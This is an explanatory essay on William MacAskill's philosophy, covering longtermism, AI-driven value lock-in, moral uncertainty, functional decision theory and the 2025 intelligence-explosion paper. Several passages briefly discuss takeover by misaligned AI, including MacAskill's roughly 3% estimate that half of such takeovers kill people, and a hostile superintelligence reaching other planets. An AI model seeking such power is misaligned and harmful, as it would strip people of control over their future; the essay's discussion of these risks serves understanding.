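# William MacAskill on longtermism, AI lock-in and preparing for an intelligence explosion

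## What is longtermism, and what did What We Owe the Future argue?

William MacAskill is a moral philosopher who helped found effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the best ways of doing good. He co-founded the charity Giving What We Can, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Global Priorities Institute, and was an associate professor at Oxford. His first book, *Doing Good Better* (2015), introduced effective altruism to general readers. *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) is an academic book about how to act when we don't know which moral view is correct, and *What We Owe the Future* (2022) is the best-known popular case for longtermism. According to his Forethought profile, he is now a senior research fellow at the research nonprofit, where he writes mainly about AI and the value of the long-run future.

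MacAskill defines longtermism as the view that influencing the long-term future for the better is one of the key moral priorities of our time. "Long-term" here means thousands or millions of years, whereas critics of short-term politics usually mean decades. Much of the discussion concerns existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A permanent worldwide dictatorship could count, even if billions of people lived under it. Longtermists compare such risks using expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In an August 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill gave the example that a 10% chance of living 100 more years adds ten years to a person's life expectancy.

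Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive domain. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. An intelligence explosion is a period of very fast growth in AI capability, which might happen if AI did most of the research that improves AI. Value lock-in happens when one set of values becomes entrenched for an extremely long time.

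### The case for longtermism

Plant's *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future* quotes the three premises of the book's argument: future people count, there could be lots of them, and we can make their lives go better. MacAskill thinks none of these is particularly controversial, but that taking them seriously "amounts to a moral revolution".

MacAskill supports the first claim with simple cases. Suppose a hiker drops some glass on a trail and knows that someone will cut themselves on it in 100 years. MacAskill argues that the delay gives the hiker no reason to leave the glass there. He therefore disagrees with anyone who discounts future wellbeing at a fixed annual rate, as the jurist Richard Posner did in a book on catastrophes. At 2% a year, a death 500 years from now counts roughly one twenty-thousandth as much as a death today, so the far future has almost no effect on the calculation.

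The second premise is that a very large number of people could live in the future. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, and if it lasts as long as a typical mammal species, MacAskill estimates that about 1,000 people will live in the future for every person alive now. The Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, and a civilisation that reached other stars could last far longer. MacAskill gives some probability to each of these futures and some to extinction within a few centuries, and the average number of future people is still enormous.

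The argument depends most on its remaining premise, that people can make a lasting difference. MacAskill thinks they can do so by preventing extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, or by improving the values that guide whatever society survives. He rules out faster economic growth because it mostly brings forward a technological plateau that humanity would reach within some thousands of years anyway. He is also unimpressed by the QWERTY keyboard, the famous example of technological lock-in, because somebody who expected to type for a million years would take the time to switch to a better layout.

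MacAskill also defends a bolder thesis with the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2019) argue that in a wide class of decisions the best option, judged beforehand, is one whose effects on the very long-run future are best. In his *Summary* of the paper, Thornley separates this claim about value from a second claim about what people ought to do. In *The moral case for long-term thinking*, MacAskill, Greaves and Thornley (2021) argue that efforts to benefit the long-term future are morally required, because the benefits are large and the personal sacrifices comparatively small.

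The book claims only that helping the far future is "a key priority". MacAskill gave 80,000 Hours two reasons: he is far more confident of this weaker claim, and the difference hardly matters in practice while society spends perhaps 0.1% of its resources on protecting future generations. He would be satisfied with 1%. Reich and Manuali, in *The Long Long Long Run*, suspect that he weakened the claim to win people over, and ask what to make of a philosopher who softens the logic of an argument to make it palatable. They have a point, because nothing in the three premises limits the priority to 1% or 50% of resources. MacAskill limits it because he expects the best targeted opportunities to run out, after which helping the far future would be the same as building a flourishing society. He admits that he does not know where that point lies.

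### Significance, persistence and contingency

MacAskill judges whether an action matters in the long run by multiplying three quantities. Significance is the average value that a state of affairs adds while it lasts. Persistence is how long it lasts. Contingency is the share of that time for which the world would have lacked it without the action. Suppose a reform lasts 1,000 years. If it would have come anyway 50 years later, the reformers added 50 years of benefit and the contingency is 0.05. If it would never have come without them, the contingency is 1 and they achieved twenty times as much.

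MacAskill's main historical case is the abolition of slavery, which was clearly significant. Its persistence is partly a projection, since abolition is less than two centuries old in most of the world, but he has other evidence that values can last. According to the *Short summary of What We Owe The Future*, concern for animals in India goes back thousands of years to Vedic teaching, and Confucianism, once a fairly obscure school, kept its influence for over a thousand years after its rise under the Han dynasty.

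MacAskill argues that the abolition of slavery was contingent, meaning that it might not have happened. He says the common assumption that industrial economies were bound to drop slavery is now well out of fashion among historians. Wyman-McCarthy (2023), in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, writes that most eighteenth-century Britons who thought about the slave trade at all saw it as unalterable, until a small group of London activists began campaigning in the late 1780s. The Netherlands was arguably the first modern economy, yet its abolitionist petitions gathered almost no signatures. MacAskill suggests that if the Industrial Revolution had started there, modern technology and widespread slavery might have existed side by side. He puts the odds that present levels of technology would have brought abolition at perhaps 50/50, and concedes that some historians see abolition as one part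 of a broader movement towards liberalism and democracy.

One comparison between two countries is weak evidence for a probability. Who brought about abolition is also disputed. MacAskill's hero is Benjamin Lay, an eccentric Quaker whom he calls a moral entrepreneur. *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, published on Crooked Timber, objects that this account passes over Toussaint Louverture, John Brown and Lincoln, and credits moral change with what revolt, war and payments to slaveowners achieved. Even if that objection is right, abolition could be just as contingent. But MacAskill wants to show that a few people with good arguments can redirect history, so the practical lesson would change if abolition had depended on force instead.

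### What MacAskill said about AI in 2022

MacAskill compares present-day society to molten glass, which is still malleable but may at some point cool and set. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) identifies the contentious assumption as a historical pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity". MacAskill expects this rigidity mainly because of AGI. Human rulers die and their successors drift from their goals, whereas an AI system can copy itself indefinitely with its goals intact. The report *AGI and lock-in* concludes that institutions run by AGI could competently pursue almost any fixed set of values for millions of years.

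The danger would remain even if AI were perfectly obedient. MacAskill asks his listeners to imagine second-century Rome about to build AGI. By his account, a tenth of the population owned slaves and crowds enjoyed watching people die. Even if alignment had succeeded, he would worry about a Nero or a Caligula controlling the AGI. He thinks people today are better than the Romans but still very far from the best moral views, so even well-meaning people could do great damage by locking in values they haven't reflected on.

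MacAskill therefore wants a morally exploratory world, one that leaves time for argument and experiment before anything becomes permanent. He does not trust powerful people to do this unprompted. He knows of no one who gained power and then hired advisers, including moral philosophers, to try to change their own ideology. But he grants that AI might also speed up ethical reflection, so that a long process of moral inquiry could fit into a decade.

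Most of MacAskill's probability estimates appeared in an endnote. He put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI this century at around 3%. He told 80,000 Hours that about half of such takeovers would involve killing people, and the rest would leave humanity alive but powerless. He gave technological stagnation a 35% chance and faster-than-exponential growth, perhaps driven by AI, about 30%. He gave no single date for AGI. In 2017, some people he respected had argued that there was a 50% chance of human-level AI within five years, but he looked into their argument and was not convinced.

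### The hinge of history

Two years before the book, MacAskill had argued against a belief that many longtermists found natural, the philosopher Derek Parfit's claim that we live during "the hinge of history". In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill (2019) remarked that many longtermists he knew would give this claim more than 30% credence. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) defines a time's influentialness as the expected good that a unit of resources can do if someone spends it directly at that time. The hinge claim is then that, of the astronomical number of people who will ever live, those alive now are among the most influential.

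His first argument is that, before looking at any evidence, people should treat their place in history as a random draw, so the chance of being among the *m* most influential of *n* people is *m/n*. With a trillion trillion people to come, the chance of being in the top million is one in a million trillion. Even with only a hundred trillion people, it is one in 100 million, and raising that to one in ten would take evidence that favours the claim of being in the top million by a factor of about ten million. A randomised trial with a p-value of 0.05 provides a factor of about three. MacAskill also finds the claim "fishy". He thinks a chain of reasoning that puts its author at the centre of cosmic history has probably gone wrong, just as a supposedly shuffled pack of cards dealt in perfect order was probably never shuffled.

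The second argument is inductive. A well-educated European in 1600 thought slavery was natural and believed that witches summoned storms, and would have done better to pass money on to us than to spend it. Knowledge has kept improving since, so our successors will probably use resources better than we can. They would also have more to use, because money invested at a 5% real return multiplies about 17,000-fold in 200 years. This gives an impartial altruist a reason to invest now and give later.

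MacAskill took seriously two reasons to think the present is unusually influential. Humanity still lives on one planet, where a single person can reach almost everyone else, and economic growth is abnormally fast and cannot last. If the economy grew at 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would be 10^19 times its present size for every atom in the galaxy. He granted that influence could well peak at some point in the coming few millennia, but denied that there was strong reason to single out our own generation. *The Hinge of History Hypothesis* (Mogensen, 2022) disputes both of MacAskill's main arguments and finds unresolved ambiguities in the definition of influence.

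MacAskill has since moved closer to the view he doubted. In 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that he had "really changed" his view on AI timelines and took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, a January 2026 Forethought paper, he and Guive Assadi write that moments of lock-in may well come within our lifetimes, with AGI a key one. This is less of a reversal than it seems, because in 2020 he complained that the case for an imminent lock-in rested on informal arguments, without data or extrapolated trends, and rapid progress in AI has since supplied some of both. The base-rate argument still counts against calling this the most influential time ever. But the advice to invest assumes that the money can still change something later, and after a lock-in in the next few decades it couldn't.

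### Three objections

Philosophers have debated longtermism at length, most recently in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), an Oxford University Press volume of about thirty chapters by supporters and critics. The volume includes the Greaves and MacAskill paper. Greaves edited it with Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad, who is one of longtermism's most persistent critics.

The cluelessness objection is that people can't aim for good long-term effects if they can't foresee what their actions will do over thousands of years. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours in 2022 that a version of this objection worries him more than any other serious one. John Stuart Mill and his circle, for example, were briefly longtermists and wanted Britain to leave coal in the ground for future generations. But they badly underestimated the reserves, and success might have slowed the Industrial Revolution. People a century from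 now may judge today's concern with AI and pandemics in the same way.

Longtermists can answer that they need foresight only in unusual cases. Extinction is permanent, so anyone who lowers its probability does not need to trace the consequences year by year. But this answer limits longtermism's scope. Greaves and Tarsney (2023) observe in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard case covers only a small set of risks and choices. It also assumes that people know which actions lower the risk, and MacAskill concedes that attention to the power of AI may have sped up its development. His fallback is to favour actions that look good from many perspectives. Clean energy, for example, cuts deadly air pollution, slows climate change and saves coal that survivors of a catastrophe might need. Preventing war is another candidate. This advice is sensible, but people who are not longtermists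 could follow it too.

**Tiny probabilities of vast value.** Peter Wolfendale, reviewing the book for The Philosopher, illustrates expected value with the choice of a lottery ticket over a third packet of crisps. Longtermism can look like a similar bet on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, cutting the risk of extinction by one part in ten billion saves 10,000 lives in expectation, which counts as better than saving 9,000 people today for certain. MacAskill wrote in the hinge essay that nobody has a good theory of how to weigh such prospects, but he argues that the actual risks are not tiny. He put the probability of AI takeover at 3%, and Next Big Idea Club's *What We Owe the Future*, his own short version of the book, cites a forecast of almost 1% for a pandemic that kills over 95% of humanity this century. This answers the objection for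 governments, which can change such risks appreciably, but it is a weaker answer for a single donor, whose chance of changing the outcome really is tiny.

Thorstad disputes how much value is at stake. In the podcast interview *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*, he distinguishes the risk in one period from the cumulative risk over all of them. The difference matters in a simple model where each century that humanity survives has value *v* and the risk of extinction is *r* in every century. The expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. If the risk is 20%, that equals four centuries' worth of value, and halving the risk in this century alone raises it to four and a half. Removing this century's risk altogether would add exactly one century's worth, whatever the value of *r*, because the later risks remain.

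Reducing risk has an astronomical payoff only if the danger later passes. If the risk fell to 0.1% per century after this one, the same halving would be worth 100 centuries instead of half a century. Longtermists call this the time of perils hypothesis, and MacAskill accepts that the argument needs it. He wrote in the hinge essay that if risk stays high indefinitely, there is no longer a reason to place enormous value on reducing it. One traditional reason to expect a drop is that people will settle other planets, but he pointed out that distance gives little protection against a hostile superintelligence. The drop would therefore have to come from wiser institutions or from a technology that makes civilisation stable, which is close to a good kind of lock-in.

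**Population ethics.** Preventing extinction mostly allows people to exist who otherwise would not. Many people feel that it is good to make existing people happy but neutral to create new happy people. MacAskill replies that it would be wrong to create someone who lived ten years in agony, and that if the badness of a life counts against creating it, the goodness of a wonderful life should count in favour. Defenders of neutrality can reject this symmetry on the ground that a miserable child has a complaint and an unconceived one does not. Kieran Setiya, another doubter, takes the book to imply that humanity's survival matters more than preventing suffering and death in the short term (*The New Moral Mathematics*, 2022). The summary of his review that DesPardes reprinted calls the book's arguments "shaky". Long Now Boston, which directs readers to the review, quotes a rival view that we should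 care about the continuation of the human story, and that the number of lives does not matter in itself. Someone who held that view would still want to prevent extinction, but would have no reason to multiply its badness by trillions.

MacAskill's better reply is that longtermism does not need the disputed premise. If a great many people will live in the future in any case, it matters whether they live in a flourishing society or under a perpetual dictatorship, and one can care about that while staying neutral about how many there are. The reply works, but it gives up the part of the programme whose long-run effect is easiest to foresee. Longtermists must then rely on their ability to improve the values and institutions of a distant future, where the problem of cluelessness is most severe.

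## How should we choose when unsure about ethics or about rational choice itself?

Philosophers may never agree on whether it is good to create happy people, but governments and donors still have to act. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, point out that people can remain morally uncertain even when they know all the relevant facts. Someone with £20 may know exactly how many children it could protect from malaria, but not whether she is obliged to give up a restaurant meal to protect them.

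Their default advice for such cases is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness, according to a moral theory, is the strength of the reasons that the theory gives for choosing it. A person's credence in a theory is her degree of belief in it, from 0 to 1. The expected choiceworthiness of an option A is

Σ (credence in theory *i*) × (choiceworthiness of A according to theory *i*),

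summed over every theory in which she has some credence.

A theory that someone thinks is probably false can still determine what they should do if it puts much more at stake. The philosopher Peter Singer argues that people in rich countries who don't give much of their income to the very poor act as wrongly as someone who walks past a drowning child. Suppose a woman has 10% credence in this and 90% credence that she should spend $3,200 on herself, which is roughly the cost of saving a child's life on the estimate MacAskill and his co-authors use. They think it would be wrong to refuse to pay that much even for a one-in-ten chance of saving a drowning child, and infer that at least ten times as much is at stake if Singer is right. If the smaller stake is 1 and the larger is 10, giving has an expected gain of 0.1 × 10 = 1 and an expected loss of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so she should give. At 5% credence,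 the expected gain would be 0.5 and the expected loss 0.95, so she should keep the money.

MacAskill and colleagues argue that we should treat moral doubt the same way as doubt about facts. They answer the objection that moral truths can't have probabilities because they hold necessarily by pointing out that mathematical truths hold necessarily too. Someone who hasn't worked out the thousandth digit of π should still pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the digit is 7. They also imagine a woman who refuses to eat any animal that is a person but is unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is about chickens' minds or about the moral standard for being a person, and it would be odd if she had to find out which before deciding whether to eat chicken.

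### Two ways to avoid the calculation

The simplest alternative, which the book calls My Favorite Theory, is to act on the theory one finds most likely. The main counterexample concerns Susan, a doctor with one vial of medicine and two dying patients, a woman called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. Susan thinks chimpanzee welfare is equally likely to count for nothing or to count as much as human welfare.

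| Option | Value if chimpanzees count for nothing | Value if they count fully | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the vial | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting the vial is clearly the sensible choice, because either alternative risks doing something seriously wrong. But both theories say that splitting it is slightly wrong, so nobody who simply follows one of them will do it.

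My Favorite Theory also depends on how people count theories. Someone with 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a view that forbids killing one person to save ten would have to kill the one. If she notices that her utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions, at 30% each, her favourite theory becomes the one that forbids the killing. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend the approach, propose to treat two theories as one only if the person is certain she will never face a choice where they prescribe different acts. But this divides theories very finely. A person with 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the worse off, would have to act as a utilitarian.

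Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman hold that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral theory, whatever her doubts about it. MacAskill and colleagues reply with a variant of Susan's case in which she can pay $5 for a letter from her future self, who has reflected on the moral status of animals. Whichever theory is true, buying the letter is worse than doing the right thing at once. Yet in some sense she clearly ought to buy it, and the true theory alone can't explain why.

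Weatherson objects that a good person cares about helping the needy and keeping promises, and that caring about rightness as such is a fetish. The reply is that a good person cares about both, since someone who comes to see an act as wrong should change what she cares about. Another objection is that the doubts never end, because people can also be unsure how to handle moral uncertainty, and unsure how to handle that further uncertainty. MacAskill and his co-authors answer that human beings run out of doubts after a few levels, and that every theory must contain some rule that binds people whether or not they believe it. The second point helps Weatherson, who can say that the true morality may as well be that rule. But Susan doesn't know what the true morality is, so she can't follow it, and she still has to do something with the vial.

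### Theories without a common scale

The calculation requires comparing stakes across moral theories, which have no common unit. Suppose a prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length in years. Nine more years for a 16-year-old raise that value from 4 to 5, a gain of 1, whereas a utilitarian counts a gain of 9. This suggests an exchange rate of nine to one. For a 64-year-old, the prioritarian's gain is only about 0.5, while the utilitarian's is still 9. The rate therefore nearly doubles, and neither theory gives a reason to prefer one rate to the other.

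Some moral theories rank options but don't measure how much better one is than another. On Kant's view, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone, but it seems meaningless to ask by how much. For such theories, MacAskill and colleagues borrow the Borda rule from voting theory. If there are no ties, an option earns one point from a theory for each option ranked below it, and those points are multiplied by one's credence in the theory.

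They apply the rule to a judge who is confident that a defendant is innocent but knows that if she acquits him, a crowd will riot and kill several people. She has 35% credence in a theory that ranks conviction first, then a retrial, then acquittal. She has 34% credence in the order retrial, acquittal, conviction, and 31% in acquittal, retrial, conviction. A retrial scores highest at 1.34, followed by acquittal at 0.96 and conviction at 0.70. Under My Favorite Theory she would convict, even though theories with 65% of her credence rank conviction last.

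Other theories do assign amounts of value to options, but they share no common unit with rival theories. The table shows two such theories, which a person considers equally likely to be true.

| Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Average of raw scores | Average Borda points | Average after variance voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 1 | −0.30 |
| B | 9 | 90 | 49.5 | 1 | 0.59 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 50 | 1 | −0.30 |

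C wins on the raw scores, but only because Theory 2 happens to use larger numbers. The Borda rule produces a three-way tie because it doesn't count how close B comes to the best option on both theories. Variance voting, the method the book recommends here, gives every theory's scores the same variance, a standard measure of spread. One subtracts each theory's average score, divides by its standard deviation, and then maximises expected choiceworthiness as before, which makes B the easy winner.

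The argument for variance voting is that equally credible theories should have equal influence. A theory that scores every option the same has no influence on the choice, and the standard deviation measures how far a theory is from that. However, both voting rules are sensitive to how people count options. In one trolley case, the Borda rule favours flicking a switch that saves five people but kills one. If the switch can move either left or right, with the same effect, the rule favours doing nothing. Assigning each option a size, so that dividing an option also divides its weight, removes this inconsistency, but the result can then depend on the sizes.

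These methods also bear on fanaticism, the objection that a theory with tiny credence and enormous stakes will dictate every choice. If some theory held that lying is infinitely wrong, even a one-in-a-billion credence in it would outweigh everything else. MacAskill and colleagues say their approach solves this problem because it uses only the information each theory provides. A theory on which no amount of good can justify a lie plausibly only ranks acts, as Kant's does. There is then no infinite value to multiply by the theory's credence, and the Borda rule keeps its influence in proportion to that credence.

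The choice of scale matters even when all the numbers are finite. Ted Lockhart proposed giving every theory the same distance between its best and worst options. Suppose a woman has 99% credence in a utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is 10 billion lives of agony, and 1% in an absolute ban on lying. On Lockhart's scale, a lie is as bad as those 10 billion lives, so she must not lie to a murderer at her door to save her family, even if her credence in the ban falls to 0.000001%. Variance voting shrinks the ban's scale, because a theory that puts nearly every act at one extreme or the other has a large variance for its range.

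This reply doesn't limit the influence of the theory with larger stakes when two theories do share a unit. For example, a view that counts only people alive now and a view that counts everyone who will ever live could both measure value in lives. A small credence in the wider view would then settle most decisions in favour of longtermism. People who already distrust tiny probabilities of vast value will find that at least as hard to accept.

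### Newcomb's problem

People can also be unsure what makes a choice rational. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) compare three answers using Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1 million if a predictor, who is right 99% of the time, predicted that the chooser would take only the opaque box. Otherwise it is empty. The predictor has already filled the boxes and left.

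Under evidential decision theory (EDT), people should choose the act that would be the best news. Taking only the opaque box is worth 0.99 × $1 million = $990,000 in expectation, and taking both is worth $11,000, so under EDT they should take only the opaque box. Under causal decision theory (CDT), people should choose the act with the best effects. The contents can no longer change, and taking both boxes adds $1,000 whatever the opaque box holds, so under CDT they should take both.

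Under functional decision theory (FDT), people should choose as if they were setting the output of their decision procedure everywhere it runs. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has an accurate model of the chooser, so a different output would have meant a different prediction, and under FDT the chooser should take one box. FDT differs from EDT when a correlation doesn't involve anyone's reasoning. Suppose a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Under EDT, people shouldn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence that they have the lesion. Under CDT and FDT, people who enjoy smoking should smoke, since the lesion doesn't depend on their decision. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that followers of FDT do better than followers of CDT in Newcomb's problem and better than followers of EDT in the smoking case.

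### The bomb in the left box

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) responds with a case he calls Bomb. The last man in the universe must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a live bomb, and he will burn slowly to death if he takes that box. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated him to find out which box he would take. She put a bomb in the left box if she predicted he would take the right one, and put nothing in it if she predicted he would take the left one. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note explaining that she predicted he would take the right box, so she put the bomb in the left. He has a happy life, and knows that nobody will ever predict his actions again.

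To compare the choices, suppose that he regards his death as equivalent to losing $10 million.

| Choice | Expected loss before he reads the note | Loss after he reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Left | $10 million × 10⁻²⁴ = $10⁻¹⁷ | $10 million |
| Right | $100 | $100 |

Before he reads the note, a policy of taking Left even if there is a bomb carries almost no risk, because the predictor will almost certainly foresee it and leave the box empty. The policy is better than taking Right unless his death is worse than losing $10²⁶. Under FDT, this calculation still applies after he has read the note. If his decision procedure output Left, it would also have done so in the simulation, and there would be no bomb. CDT and EDT recommend Right because they evaluate the options given what he now knows.

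MacAskill thinks functional decision theory (FDT) is wrong because it violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that someone who is certain what each option would bring should choose the one with the best result. Some people would reply that nobody is ever completely certain, but MacAskill thinks a similar principle for near-certainty would work just as well.

He also argues that FDT often doesn't favour taking one box in Newcomb's problem. For example, the predictor might only check where people come from, because Scots tend to take one box and the English two. She wouldn't be modelling anyone's reasoning, so FDT seems to favour taking two boxes, even though the appeal of taking one box was a large part of the case for FDT.

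A related objection is that FDT makes the right choice depend on trivial differences. Suppose a physical condition like the lesion both inclines people to take one box and directly causes the money to be there. FDT then favours taking both boxes. If another agent instead checks for the condition and places the money accordingly, FDT presumably favours taking one. But some agents would barely understand what they were doing, and at some point between these cases a tiny increase in understanding would reverse FDT's recommendation.

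MacAskill's deepest objection to functional decision theory (FDT) is that there may be no fact about when two processes run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and the reverse. The two machines compute different things if the sign has its usual meaning, but the same thing if it means "positive" in that country. He thinks nothing in the machines themselves determines which is true. If so, there is also no fact about whether the predictor ran the chooser's algorithm, and FDT doesn't determine what to choose.

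### Policies, acts and commitments

The most detailed defence of FDT came from Abram Demski, in comments on the *Critique*. Demski judges a policy by its expected value at the start of the problem, before anyone has read a note. A man who would take Left almost never faces the bomb. If he does, he is like a gambler who lost a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour, and the loss doesn't show that the bet was foolish. MacAskill objects that, by this standard, someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches should choose avocado even after discovering that he prefers hummus. Demski answers that a policy can depend on what a person learns, and that the best policy to choose in advance is to eat whichever he turns out to like.

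Another commenter pointed out that the case doesn't specify what the simulated man sees. If he sees an empty left box, he will take it. A real man who finds a bomb then knows that the predictor has made her rare mistake, and he should take Right even under a policy-based theory. The dispute arises only if the simulated man sees a bomb too.

Demski also reasonably answers the charge about trivial differences by pointing out that any theory's advice can flip when a small change tips the balance between two options. FDT's defenders can add that Yudkowsky and Soares allow the link between choice and prediction to weaken by degrees. Demski concedes more on indeterminacy, calling it a "grave difficulty" to specify what would follow if a fixed procedure had a different output, though he thinks CDT must eventually face the same problem. Indeterminacy seems a more serious weakness than Bomb. FDT's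 defenders knowingly reject Guaranteed Payoffs, so Bomb will persuade only people who already accept that principle, whereas everyone needs to know what FDT recommends.

MacAskill doesn't deny that people can benefit from being disposed to take Left, but he distinguishes the best disposition to have from the rational act to perform, and suggests that CDT can assess both. In a prisoner's dilemma, each person does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. MacAskill says that defecting can be the rational act even if it is best to be a cooperative person, because others reward cooperativeness. Demski replies that a follower of CDT who could choose a procedure for later problems would often choose FDT, which he thinks counts against CDT. MacAskill can accept that choice, since a utilitarian may also do more good by not thinking like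 one. He adds that the best procedure depends on the world, and that nobody should adopt FDT where people burn its followers at the stake.

Wolfgang Schwarz, a decision theorist who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, reached a similar verdict. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he says he recommended major revisions and the editors rejected the paper. He imagines someone who can avoid ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer, with no effect on anyone's future behaviour. Functional decision theory favours refusing, because people who predictably refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz finds this insane, but admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

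Schwarz's other objections don't rest on that intuition. He describes a man who knows that having children will make him miserable and believes that his father followed FDT when facing the same choice. If following FDT meant not having children, the man might not exist, so under FDT he should have children and be miserable. Schwarz also points out that using FDT requires supposing a mathematical falsehood, that a fixed function has an output it doesn't have. In ordinary logic anything follows from such a falsehood, including that the opaque box is both full and empty. He would rather design agents who follow CDT but have some pride and care about others, since they too would refuse blackmail and cooperate with their twins.

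A July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong proposes recasting this family of theories as "commitment theory". If FDT is about which commitments to make, much of the disagreement disappears. Even under CDT, a man who could bind himself before the predictor ran her simulation should bind himself to Left, because the commitment would cause her to leave the box empty. The remaining disagreement is about the man who never bound himself and is now looking at a bomb. One commenter on the *Critique*, who defends a policy-based theory, admitted having no good reply to a selfish person who chooses Right at that point.

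### Betting on a decision theory

Someone unsure whether to follow evidential decision theory (EDT) or causal decision theory (CDT) can treat them like rival moral theories. In *The evidentialist's wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2019) argue that an altruist should usually follow EDT, even if she has considerably more credence in CDT. They point out that other people may reason as she does, so her choice is evidence about theirs, and an altruist cares about the results of all those choices. This raises the stakes on EDT but not on CDT, because her choice doesn't cause theirs.

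Suppose the boxes in a Newcomb problem contain medicine. Taking one box saves five more lives than taking two according to evidential decision theory (EDT), but ten fewer according to causal decision theory (CDT). For someone with 90% credence in CDT and 10% in EDT, the case for two boxes is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 lives, and the case for one box is worth 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 lives. If she is one of 100 altruists who face the same problem and will all choose alike, EDT's stake rises to 500 lives. The case for one box is then worth 50 lives, while the case for two boxes is still worth 9. The stakes are easier to compare than in ethics, because both decision theories count the same lives. But the argument for one box works only if more people choose as she does than choose the opposite. It is also open to the objection that it is fanatical, since in a large enough universe even a minute credence in EDT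 would be enough to favor one box.

The wager doesn't favour taking Left in Bomb, because EDT and CDT both recommend Right. Hedging seems to favour Right even for a man with 99% credence in FDT and 1% in CDT. If his death is equivalent to losing $10 million, weighting the stakes by his credences gives about $99 in favour of Left and about $100,000 in favour of Right. A defender of FDT would answer that the predictor also foresees hedging, so a man who hedges will almost always find a bomb in the left box and pay the $100.

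## Could AI compress a century of progress into a decade, and how should we prepare?

Since 2025, MacAskill has written mostly about how to handle a very fast transition to advanced AI. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. To illustrate, they imagine the century after 1925 happening ten times as fast. The bombing of Hiroshima comes three months after the start of the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real crisis, thought that a decision within 24 hours would have been far riskier.

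People would still think, argue and hold elections at their usual pace while technology sped up. If everything sped up equally, history would take the same course faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the mismatch to living through a century of new technology while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

### How fast AI research effort grows

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers needed to match it. The supply of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. AI effort grows much faster, because the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year, while the computing power available for running models (inference compute) grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends allow 25 times as many AI researchers of the same quality each year.

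At first this growth adds little to total research effort. Two years before AI matches human research effort, it does 1/625 as much research as people do. At parity, total effort is twice the human level, and a year later it is 26 times the human level.

The main evidence for the tenfold figure is falling prices. In late 2022, a million tokens (short pieces of text) from GPT-3.5 cost $20, and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04. MacAskill and Moorhouse also cite trends in training, where computing power grows 4.5-fold a year and better algorithms cut the computation needed about threefold. They assume that running costs fall roughly in line with the product of these two rates. But in a footnote they give a less favourable rule for language models, under which halving the running cost takes four times as much effective training compute. Running costs would then fall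 only about 3.2-fold a year, and AI research effort would grow about eightfold. The price data support the higher figure, but prices also fall because chips get cheaper, and the growth in computing power may already include some of the gain from cheaper chips.

Later estimates are higher, but they measure different things. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, twice the 2025 paper's rate. Estimates from benchmarks may include improvements made after the main training run, which MacAskill and Moorhouse count separately as another threefold gain. Epoch AI (November 2026), in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year*, estimates that the capacity of all AI chips sold to date to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Newer chips account for much of the rise, and Epoch AI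 expects the pace to slow. The 2.5-fold figure covers raw computing power, so substituting the new numbers would not correctly update the 25.

All this matters only if AI can do researchers' jobs. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse thought AI would probably match human researchers within two decades, and quite possibly within a few years. They noted that GPT-4 had done only slightly better than random guessing on a test of doctoral-level science questions, and that 18 months later the best models outscored experts. They also conceded that benchmarks consist of self-contained tasks with quick feedback, whereas researchers have to choose what to work on and may wait days for a result.

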